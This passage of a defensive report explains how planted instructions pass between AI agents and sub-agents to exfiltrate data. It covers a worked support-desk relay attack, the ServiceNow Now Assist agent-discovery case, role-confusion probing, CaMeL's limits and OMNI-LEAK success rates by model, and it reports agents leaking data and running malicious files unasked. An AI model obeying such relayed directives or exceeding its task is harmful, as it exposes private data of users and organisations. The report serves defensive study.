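# Detecting injected instructions that one AI agent passes to another to steal data

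## Agents, sub-agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The model tends to follow instructions wherever they occur in the text it reads, so someone who can add a sentence to that text can sometimes steer the model. The attack does little harm if the model can only write replies, but it can do more if the model can read a company's files and send email. It is also harder to trace when one model hands work to another, because the first model can pass on the planted instruction with the work.

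### Agents and tool calls

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop and can act through tools. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) similarly writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left that out because in some systems another model sets it.

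A *tool call* is a structured request by an agent to run a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model cannot run the function itself, so it writes the function's name and input values in a fixed format, such as `read_order(number="12345")`. The program around the model, called the *harness*, recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call or gives its final answer.

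The harness is useful to defenders because every tool call reaches it as structured data before anything happens. Ordinary code can therefore log the call, compare it with a policy or refuse it. A harness may do none of this, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the systems around it. The loop also lets in outside text. When an agent opens a web page, the words on the page join the user's request in the agent's *context*, which is all the text the model has before it.

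### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Some products use several agents. The *orchestrator* receives the user's request, splits it up and assigns the parts to other agents. A *sub-agent* gets its task from another agent instead of the user, in a message called a *delegation*.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of the company's Claude assistant. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent searches on its own and returns condensed findings. The lead agent then compiles an answer or decides that it needs another round. The lead agent writes its delegations in ordinary prose. When Anthropic first let it keep these short, the sub-agents misread them or repeated each other's searches. Anthropic now wants each delegation to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools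 and sources, and the limits of the task. Because legitimate delegations are full of instructions, a detector cannot treat instructions as suspicious in themselves.

Why split the work at all? Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three reasons:

- **Separate context.** Models get worse as irrelevant text piles up in front of them. A customer-support agent that looks up an order may take in more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history when it needs 50 to 100 of them. A sub-agent can read the history and pass back only the order's status and date.
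- **Parallel work.** Several sub-agents can search different parts of a large question at the same time and cover more ground than one agent could within its context.
- **Specialised tools.** An agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Sub-agents with a few tools each, one for customer records and another for marketing, make fewer such mistakes.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though this is the vendor's figure for its own product on a kind of task that suits the design. Anthropic also reports that systems with several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent work. It has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, then find that giving one agent better instructions worked as well.

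Separate contexts also weaken security. A sub-agent receives the delegated task but often none of the conversation behind it. In Anthropic's sample code, the task arrives in the slot where a user's message would go. The orchestrator receives a summary but not the page it came from. Neither agent can easily check the other, which makes a *relay* possible, in which a planted instruction, or the tool call it specifies, passes from one agent to another.

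### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection looks similar to an older software weakness called SQL injection, after the database language SQL. A website that builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed may run part of that text as a command. Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, and that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect one. On this account, a model does not distinguish instructions from data and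 only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train a model to give it less weight, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented.

*Role tags* are the labels usually used to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results in a model's input. Models learn in training to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent these roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, a *probe*, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect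 of the tag. They then applied the probe to text whose style did not match its tag. It still classified text written like a user's message mostly as user text, even inside a tool-output tag. For one model, it assigned a probability of 87.6% to "user" and 9.3% to "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured role confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

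This is better evidence than most on why injection works, because it covers the mechanism as well as the outcome. However, probes need a model's internal activations, which outsiders can read only if the developer has published the weights. The effect may be stronger or weaker in the closed commercial models that many companies use.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected command. It may detect that the command came from a web page and so has no authority, whatever the wording. Or it may match the command to a type of attack from its training. They believe that current models rely mostly on matching, because human testers regularly succeed in attacking models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. If so, a high score on a fixed set of known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

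### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, such as someone who types a message into a chatbot to make it drop its developer's rules or reveal its hidden instructions. In *indirect* injection, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that the agent later reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a program to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

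Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that instructions on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open, and listed search results, emails to an automated assistant, documents in a company's own store, and imported code as other routes. Such material is called *untrusted content*, meaning any text an outsider could have written or altered. An *injected directive* is an instruction planted in untrusted content in the hope that an agent will obey it.

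The distinction between direct and indirect injection is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention a user who copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat. Ye and colleagues classify injections by whether they arrive in a user message or in tool output, which makes the pasted text a direct injection. It would be indirect if classified by who wrote it. Authorship is the better guide for data theft, because the user who pasted the text is the victim. But authorship is harder for software to establish than the channel, especially for a sub-agent, whose instructions all come from another model.

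Google found injected instructions on public web pages, according to a sponsored SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos, which summarises a Google study of April 2026. Google searched a large public archive of web pages and found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data. It also found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This account is second-hand, and the increase in attempts does not show that thefts increased. The Sophos author still counted the best-known attacks as research demonstrations.

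### Three conditions for data theft

An injected directive cannot steal anything unless the agent has the means. Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists what an agent must combine before an attacker can use it to take data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally, in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that the attacker can use to reach the agent, and has a way to send data out. Sending private data to someone not entitled to it is called *exfiltration*, and a tool call that can carry data out of the system is an *external sink*. Email is an obvious sink, but others are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, and even a link that the agent offers to the user.

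The three conditions often occur together by accident. Willison's example is a connector that gave agents access to the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anybody can file, and it could open pull requests, which are proposals to change code and can be visible to outsiders. One tool therefore met all three conditions. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown attacks of this type since 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack, and notes that vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools themselves, which the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes easy, don't get such fixes.

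Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch, say, 95% of injections. He writes that 95% is a failing grade in web security, and that attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises users to avoid combining the three conditions. That advice is sound, but many useful agents need all three to do their job, and somebody has to watch what those agents do.

### The Rule of Two

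Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. A session is a stretch of work with one context, and a new session starts with a fresh context. The properties resemble Willison's conditions but are somewhat broader.

| | Willison's condition | Meta's property |
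|---|---|---|
| A | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| B | Access to private data | Can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| C | Ability to communicate externally | Can change state or communicate externally |

The difference lies mainly in C, which includes changing state. The Rule of Two therefore covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft, since an agent can delete records or make a payment without sending anything to an attacker.

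Meta gives the example of an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. A spam message contains an instruction to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. To guard against this, the designers can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real data. They can also let it write only to trusted recipients, or require a person to check each draft before it is sent. An assistant with no real data is of little use beyond a demonstration, so the practical choice is between reading less mail and interrupting the user more often. Reading only mail from trusted senders is also imperfect protection, because they forward other people's text.

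Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not work unsupervised. A person or another reliable check must approve its actions. An agent may also change properties partway through a session. For example, it can start with web access and no private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with outside communication turned off.

The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Injected text, however persuasive, cannot give the agent a capability it lacks. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not prevent lesser harms such as a false statement in an answer. The rule also covers only one agent in one session, so several agents can hold all three properties between them while each holds only two.

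### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this sort of trick its name decades before language models. It describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

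A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In Hardy's example, a compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the system that housed it. Hardy traced the fault to these two sources of authority and to the compiler having no way to specify which one to use. His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only pass on rights the user already had.

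An agent that obeys an injected directive is in the compiler's position. It holds the user's credentials, the directive comes from a stranger, and the mail server accepts the credentials as valid. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) draw this parallel in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, where the agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever outside material it last retrieved. OpenAI makes the same point with a more innocent example, in which an invoice agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the task of signing contracts.

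David C argues that a programmer could repair Hardy's compiler, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible course is to limit what it can do while confused. David C cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's privileges.

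The rule is harder to apply with sub-agents, because the stranger's text may have shaped the instructions that the orchestrator writes to the sub-agent. Two agents that share a workspace can also leak a secret together without either doing anything that would look wrong by itself, as Hegelich and colleagues point out.

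## How an injected instruction reaches a sub-agent and takes data out

A support desk might run three agents: an orchestrator that takes requests from the support staff, a ticket agent that can read tickets and customer records, and a mail agent that can send email. Neither sub-agent could steal data by itself. The ticket agent reads untrusted content and private data but can't send anything outside the system, while the mail agent can send data out but can't open tickets or records. Each sub-agent satisfies Meta's Rule of Two, but together they have all three properties the rule covers.

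### One ticket, seven steps

An outsider files ticket 4821. Most of it is an ordinary complaint about a late delivery, but it also contains an instruction to mail the customer list to address X. Later, a support employee starts work on the ticket.

1. The user asks the orchestrator for a summary of ticket 4821.
2. The orchestrator delegates the reading to the ticket agent.
3. The ticket agent calls its reading tool, and the text of the ticket enters its context, directive included.
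4. The ticket agent calls the customer-records tool and reads the customer list.
5. The ticket agent returns a summary of the complaint, plus a "required follow-up": the customer list has to go to address X.
6. The orchestrator tells the mail agent to send the list to X.
7. The mail agent sends it.

The user gets a good summary of the complaint and has no reason to suspect anything. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) planted commands in documents that an agent would look up. Every model that ran the planted command also answered the user's question correctly.

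All the tool calls in the trace are within the agents' permissions. The ticket agent's job is to read tickets and customer records, and the mail agent's job is to send mail, so a harness that checked each call against a list of permitted tools would pass steps 3, 4 and 7. The agents are confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler.

Step 4 is the first visible departure from what the user asked for, because summarizing one complaint does not require the full customer list. It happens before any agent has relayed anything. The step is weak evidence by itself, though, since a good ticket agent might look up the customer who complained to see whether earlier parcels had also gone missing. A defender would have to distinguish a lookup of one record from a lookup of several thousand.

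The list can reach the mail agent in two ways. The ticket agent may paste the records into its reply, so that they pass through the orchestrator's context and into the delegation. Or, if the mail agent can attach files from a shared location, the ticket agent may save the records there and pass on the file's name. The messages between the agents then contain no customer details, so searching them for private data finds nothing.

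### Down, up and sideways

The shortest route starts at the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator itself opens ticket 4821, reads the directive, and tells the ticket agent to fetch the list and the mail agent to send it. The multi-agent test by Lupinacci and colleagues followed the same route. An agent that talked to the user read a planted document containing a command. It had no terminal to run the command, so it passed the command to a second agent that had one. This route is the easiest for a defender to examine, because the orchestrator's context contains the user's request, the outsider's text and the resulting delegation.

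In the seven-step trace, the directive enters at the ticket agent, goes up to the orchestrator in step 5 and then down to the mail agent in step 6. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this route in tests with a database agent in place of the ticket agent. The ticket agent needs no way to contact the mail agent, or even information that one exists, because the orchestrator connects them.

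An attack that goes up to the orchestrator and back down to another sub-agent is harder to carry out. The ticket agent has to obey the directive, and then the orchestrator has to adopt the follow-up as part of its own plan. If either declines, the theft fails. The mail agent is very likely to comply, since its whole job is to send what the orchestrator tells it to send. The advantage for the attacker is that the trail is split across three contexts, and the mail agent's context, where the theft happens, contains nothing written by an outsider.

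A check made only when the orchestrator delegates work would also miss this attack, because the delegation in step 2 is harmless and the ticket agent starts following the injected instruction only afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic approval system for the company's coding agent, gives this as the reason for inspecting a sub-agent's work both when it is delegated and when it is returned.

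On the sideways route, one agent recruits another at its own level, even though neither the user nor the designer put the two in the same workflow. This is possible only where agents can find or contact one another. The agent that reads the planted text might be quite weak, since what matters is which other agents it can call on.

A sideways attack does not need a planted document if the attacker controls one of the agents. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied conversations between agents over Agent2Agent, a protocol for connecting them. The protocol lets agents remember recent exchanges, so a conversation can run over many messages. Unit 42 found that a malicious agent could use an established conversation to pass hidden instructions to the other agent among otherwise harmless requests and responses. A company that connects its agents to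 those of a supplier or customer takes on this risk even if its own agents never open a web page.

### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that companies use to run IT help desks and similar services, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published research by Aaron Costello on how one Now Assist agent could involve other agents in a task that no user had requested.

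Three defaults made this possible:

- Both language models that customers could choose for conversational agents supported *agent discovery*, the feature by which agents find one another.
- Agents that a customer deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically, and members of a team could call on each other.
- ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

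An administrator could therefore publish two agents for unrelated purposes without noticing that they can work together. In the background, one software component manages the flow of work, and when an agent cannot complete a task, another component searches the team for an agent that can. In effect, the agent that read the ticket passes work to a peer, although a kind of orchestrator chooses the peer.

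Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user. The ticket contained an instruction to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator asked for work on the planted ticket, the agents carried out the instruction. The low-privileged user could then open their own ticket and read the restricted text.

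The data got out through an update to a record that the attacker could read, so a list of external sinks limited to mail and web requests would have missed it. In other tests, Costello had agents email data out from a system with mail enabled and give a malicious user the administrator role. The tests succeeded with ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection switched on.

The theft worked because the agents acted with an administrator's privileges. Unless a customer configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents use the privileges of the user who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the ticket. This makes actions traceable to the logged-in user, which ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents as an advantage. That is true for ordinary work, but in this attack the log records an administrator reading a restricted ticket and copying it into another, both of which administrators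 are allowed to do.

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which replied that the system was working as intended. The reply is understandable on the company's own terms, since agent discovery had done what it was designed to do, customers could change every setting involved, and the agents had used the administrator's privileges as documented. But the same facts make the attack hard to distinguish from normal service. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports Costello's view that only a person in the loop would fix the problem, though this would take away some of the automation customers are paying for. He thought customers should at least have to opt in to communication between agents.

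ServiceNow changed its documentation to explain the risk and emailed customers about it, but left the feature on by default. It was still on by default when AdExchanger wrote about it in early 2026. ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw, also reported by Costello, within the month. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) describes that bug, which let someone without a login act as another user. The impersonation bug broke a rule that the software was meant to enforce, whereas no rule on the platform stopped a ticket-sorting agent from asking another agent for help.

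AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security for ServiceNow customers, and it announced a product for monitoring these agents on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). Costello gave no success rate, and his attacks depended on tools that ran without a person's approval. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classifies his report as risk research, not as an incident. However, ServiceNow never disputed that its agents behaved as he described, and the case involves a commercial product with its own ready-made agents, unlike most of the academic experiments.

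ServiceNow has since moved towards controlling how agents delegate to each other. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) describes AI Passport, a signed credential that states what an agent may do at each point in a workflow. Those permissions can narrow as one agent delegates to the next. The article closely follows ServiceNow's announcement and includes no test results. Against Costello's attack, narrowing permissions would matter more than the credential itself, because a record-updating agent acts within its own permissions when it updates a record. AI Passport would catch the attack only if a request that began as ticket sorting could not carry the right to write.

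### How the text gains authority

In the support-desk trace, the directive's content hardly changes between the ticket and the mail agent's task, but its standing changes a good deal.

| Reader | Form in which the directive arrives | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent, step 3 | Part of a tool's output | A ticket from outside |
| Orchestrator, step 5 | Follow-up item in a colleague's reply | The ticket agent |
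| Mail agent, step 6 | Its assigned task | The orchestrator |

The ticket agent has the best chance of refusing, because it can see that the directive is in a customer complaint. Role confusion helps explain why it may still obey. Models tend to register a directive written like a user's message as user text, even inside a tool-output tag. Ye and colleagues found this in all four models they probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters.

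If models learned to read role tags properly, the ticket agent would be better protected, but the mail agent would gain very little. Its delegated task arrives as a user message, so the role tag matches the style of the text. Anthropic warns that the task then looks fully authorised within the sub-agent. A mail agent that read role tags perfectly would still carry it out. Anthropic therefore runs a check at the moment of delegation, while the request is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own choice.

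The orchestrator is in a more difficult position in step 5. A sub-agent's reply often arrives as a tool result, which Ye and colleagues describe as material that a model should use but never obey. However, the reply does not have to give the orchestrator an order. It falsely states that a follow-up is required, and the orchestrator only has to accept this as true and act on its own initiative. An orchestrator that ignored every follow-up would be useless, because some real tickets do require one, such as a refund due by Friday.

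Developers sometimes try to offset this by inserting a reminder into the context, such as one saying that replies from sub-agents carry no authority. Such reminders may be weaker than their labels suggest. Ye and colleagues found that the later text came in the context, the less strongly it registered as system text, and that adding system tags further down made no difference. The orchestrator's context is already long when the ticket agent replies, so a reminder inserted then would come late.

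A model that refuses a malicious command in a document can still run it when another agent passes it on. Lupinacci and colleagues tried to get 18 models to run malware on a test machine. They placed the command in the user's prompt, in a document that the agent retrieved, or in a document read by one agent that then called on another. The command ran on 17 models when it came in the prompt, on 15 when it came in the retrieved document, and on all 18 when it came through another agent, including the three that had refused it in the document.

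Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if a single attempt worked, so 18 out of 18 does not mean that the attack worked every time. The models date from mid-2025, and the task was running malware, which differs from mailing a list. Most importantly, the second agent's only job was to execute instructions from other agents and return the result. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute its compliance to trust between agents, but it may equally have been following its job description. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because the mail agent's job description is much the same, but it does matter to anyone who hopes that the next model will be more likely to refuse requests from other agents.

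In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 44% for directives placed in data that outside software returned to a coding agent. The attacks differed, so the two rates do not isolate the effect of receiving an instruction from another agent, but they do suggest that passing an instruction through another agent does not guarantee success. According to the paper, a filter on material entering the system never inspects directives that travel through internal messages.

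A model may also defer to other agents when there is no attack. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when those opinions are wrong or contradict what the model knows. The study did not involve planted instructions, but the same tendency would make the orchestrator less likely to question a follow-up item from the agent that read the ticket.

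Making agents more suspicious of one another could make them less successful at their tasks. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) points to earlier work on what it calls the trust-vulnerability paradox, in which more trust between agents improved task success but also increased over-exposure and drift in what they were authorised to do. An orchestrator that rechecked every finding against the original source would repeat its sub-agents' work and would read the planted ticket itself.

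### What goes missing on the way

The mail agent in step 7 never receives ticket 4821, so it cannot tell that the order to send the list came from a customer's complaint. A better model given the same context could not tell either. This weakness is separate from a model's tendency to obey instructions.

The user's identity can be lost along with the context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes sub-agents that call a tool with a credential that identifies the software they run in but not the user. ServiceNow's agents instead act as the logged-in user. A mail server could not tell from either credential that a stranger had written the instruction. The paper also observes that agents often pass authority down the chain without limiting it to what the next agent's task requires. An agent asked to summarise something should not inherit permission to write, and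 permission to read a page should not include permission to submit forms.

Several papers from 2026 use the word "laundering" for the way text gains credibility as it passes through a system. In *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), *trust laundering* means that each step in an automated pipeline assumes its input is as trustworthy as its own context, and no step ever decides whether to trust it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) discusses *semantic laundering*, a term it takes from Romanchuk and Bondar, in which a poorly supported claim becomes acceptable once it has crossed an interface between trusted agents. The paper focuses on whether a handoff keeps the warning that the claim is unverified. In the support desk example, the missing warning would be something like "according to the ticket", without which the follow-up reads like company procedure rather than a report of what a customer wants.

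*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that the factual content may survive such a transfer intact, but a later component can no longer tell whether it came from the environment, someone's stated preference, a model's inference or an authorised policy. The survey mostly covers what agents store in memory, where the delay makes this problem worse. If the ticket agent saved the follow-up as a note on how to handle late deliveries, the directive could return weeks later during work on another ticket. The note's wording would not show where it came from, and only a record made when the agent wrote it could.

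An orchestrator that rewords the follow-up item as a proper delegation may also remove the odd phrasing that would have given it away, or it may equally leave the item out, which would work against the attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how planted instructions changed as agents passed them along in shared files. Among the files that still carried the planted text, 72 to 80% contained a word-for-word copy of the instruction to pass it on, and copies degraded mainly because agents omitted parts. Comparing messages with the original text would therefore often find a match, at least for text of that kind. But that text was written to be copied, and a ticket agent that condenses a complaint into a summary and one follow-up item has more reason to paraphrase.

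### Relaying an instruction, a tool call or only the data

Agents can relay three different things, and each leaves its own traces in the log.

In the seven-step trace, the agents relay an instruction. The ticket agent reports that the list must go to X and the orchestrator delegates the task, both in prose, and the mail agent works out the tool call itself. The wording can change at every hop, but address X has to stay intact or the attacker receives nothing. X should therefore appear in the ticket, the ticket agent's reply, the delegation and the input values of the final call, but nowhere in the user's request. The log also contains an order with no basis in what the user asked for. A person reading the whole chain would probably see this at once, but someone who had only the mail agent's log would find a clear task from the orchestrator and an email that fulfilled it.

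The planted text may instead contain a *ready-made tool call*, with the function and its input values already filled in. The agents only have to copy it, and the last one runs it. In the test by Lupinacci and colleagues, the first agent passed the command on unchanged, and the second ran it without further persuasion. In the support desk, the ticket would contain a complete call to the mail tool, addressed to X and with the customer list attached. Such a call is easier to trace than an instruction, because it may be identical in the ticket, the messages and the call that the harness executes. It also looks out of place in a customer's complaint, since customers do not normally write in the format of the company's internal software. It is less odd in a delegation, where an orchestrator may have good reason to specify an exact recipient and attachment.

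The attack leaves the least evidence when the first agent passes on *only the data*, not the injected instruction. Suppose the user asks for a summary of ticket 4821 and a reply to the customer who filed it. The injected instruction in the ticket only has to make the ticket agent include customer records in its summary. The orchestrator passes the summary to the mail agent, which emails it to the customer. Only the ticket agent receives an instruction from the attacker. The user asked for an email to that customer, so a check that compares the mail agent's task with the user's request would find no mismatch.

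The remaining evidence in the log is that the ticket agent read the customer list without needing to, and that a message that should have held a few sentences about a late parcel contained customer records. The records may be hard to detect in the message if the agent read them in one step and summarised them in another, because a paraphrase does not match the stored records. Costello's first ServiceNow test combined two of these forms. The agents relayed an instruction among themselves, but the final step was an update to an ordinary ticket, which the attacker opened to collect the data.

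## How to tell whether a system is exposed, and how often attacks succeed

At the support desk, both sub-agents pass the Rule of Two, yet the customer list can still reach an attacker. Checking the agents one at a time would miss this weakness, so a defender has to examine them together, along with the messages that connect them. A simple diagram is enough to show whether a relay is possible. A relay's chance of success is harder to judge and depends a good deal on which models the agents run on.

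### Drawing the exposure map

An *exposure map* shows agents as nodes and the messages between them as arrows.

1. Draw a node for each agent. Draw an arrow for each delegation and another, pointing back, for each returned result. Add arrows where agents share files or memory, and where a platform lets agents find one another, as ServiceNow's does by default.
2. Mark each agent that can read untrusted content, each that can read private data and each that can reach an external sink.
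3. Follow the arrows. An agent that receives free text from an agent marked "untrusted" or "private" gets the same mark. The sink mark stays where it is, because a message does not hand over a tool. Repeat until no mark changes.
4. Look for an agent that has a sink and now carries both of the other marks. The arrows that brought them there are the route a theft would take.

The support desk gives this result:

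| Agent | Marks from its own tools | Marks after following the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Orchestrator | None | Untrusted, private |
| Mail agent | Sink | Untrusted, private, sink |

In the seven-step trace, the two arrows that matter are step 5, the ticket agent's reply to the orchestrator, and step 6, the orchestrator's delegation to the mail agent.

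When every sub-agent reports in free text to one orchestrator, untrusted text and private data can always reach the orchestrator together. Such a system is exposed as soon as the three properties exist anywhere in it, even in three different sub-agents, so the Rule of Two should apply to the whole connected group. The map becomes more informative when some arrows carry less than free text. For example, if the ticket agent could return only an order number and one of five delay codes, that arrow could not carry a directive or a customer list, and the mail agent would keep its single mark.

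Three mistakes make a system look safer on the map than it is. The first is to mark what the designers expect an agent to read instead of what it can reach. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a system that finished reading a harmless file, then explored the folder unasked and ran a malicious file it found there. The second is to draw the map for an ordinary user. Agents often work with the privileges of whoever is using them, so an agent may be able to reach private data for a manager but not for a junior employee. The map should assume the most privileged user. The third is to leave out sinks that do not look like communication, such as a record that an outsider can open.

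The map can also overstate exposure because it ignores the order in which agents work. For example, it would flag a mail agent that always finishes before anyone opens a ticket. It does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed, either.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Putting a stronger defence on every agent does not necessarily change where a system is exposed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents. Under CaMeL, one model writes the agent's plan as a program, using only the user's request, and a separate model without tools handles any untrusted content, so outside text can fill in values but can't add a tool call to the plan.

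One experiment used a system of three agents on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed exactly the plans they would have followed without the attack, but the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary, which carried the instruction, into the notification agent's task. The notification agent treated that task as the user's request, so its planning model read the instruction as trusted text and added an email to the attacker.

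All three agents had kept CaMeL's guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that such failures are close to unavoidable. Given mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system of two or more agents will, as a whole, break the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted content. This is a worst-case result, meaning that some request allows an attack, though most may not. On their larger benchmark, running CaMeL separately on each agent cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had also switched off CaMeL's optional rules about who may receive which data, and such a rule might have stopped the email.

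### OMNI-LEAK

The most detailed measurements of data theft through relayed instructions come from OMNI-LEAK, which Naik and colleagues published in February 2026. Their basic system had three agents. An orchestrator took the user's question, an SQL agent turned it into database queries, and a notification agent could write emails. The database held a public table of employees and a private table that included their social security numbers.

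When a user without the right privileges asked a question, access control kept the SQL agent from reading the private table or even finding out that it existed. However, an attacker without those privileges could plant text in a department-name field in the public table. When a privileged user later asked about departments, the SQL agent read the planted text with that user's access.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks using four kinds of persuasion, such as presenting the theft as a compliance requirement. Each attack had an explicit version, in which the attacker knew the names of the tables and columns, and an implicit version, in which the attacker did not. The researchers tested each version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, from 5 to 100 rows per table, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if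 the correct numbers went to the correct address.

Their main measure is the expected number of queries per successful attack, which is the total number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. Each figure below comes from 500 runs. The three figures in each cell are for the small, medium and large databases.

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker does not know it |
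|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, no leak, no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

A few values differ between the paper's tables. For the large database, when the attacker does not know its layout, GPT-4.1 mini has 9 in one table and 13 in another. For the small database, when the attacker knows the layout, another table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 33 instead of 17, which would make it more resistant than GPT-4.1 in that setting.

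Database size had no consistent effect on the thefts. Naik and colleagues also conclude that hiding the database's layout offers little protection. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but attacks on GPT-4.1 took roughly two to three times as many queries when the attacker didn't know the layout. Adding two more sub-agents, for reports and scheduling, had no consistent effect on the results.

The planted text caused wrong answers to ordinary questions far more often than it leaked data. When the attacker knew the layout of the medium database, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the harmless questions fell from 98% to 63.4%, while only about one run in 17 leaked data. Sudden wrong answers to simple questions may therefore be a sign of failed attacks. Accuracy under attack tended to fall further with the larger databases.

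Claude Sonnet 4's clean record did not hold in two simpler versions of the system, which had no notification agent. There, the planted instruction was to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. With knowledge of the layout, the attack succeeded about once in 9 to 15 queries. In the logs, the model called a planted instruction to send an email malicious, but complied with a nearly identical instruction to copy the data. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that training had taught the model to recognise phishing. An organisation that tests its agents only with instructions to send email could easily miss this kind of weakness.

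### One weak sub-agent

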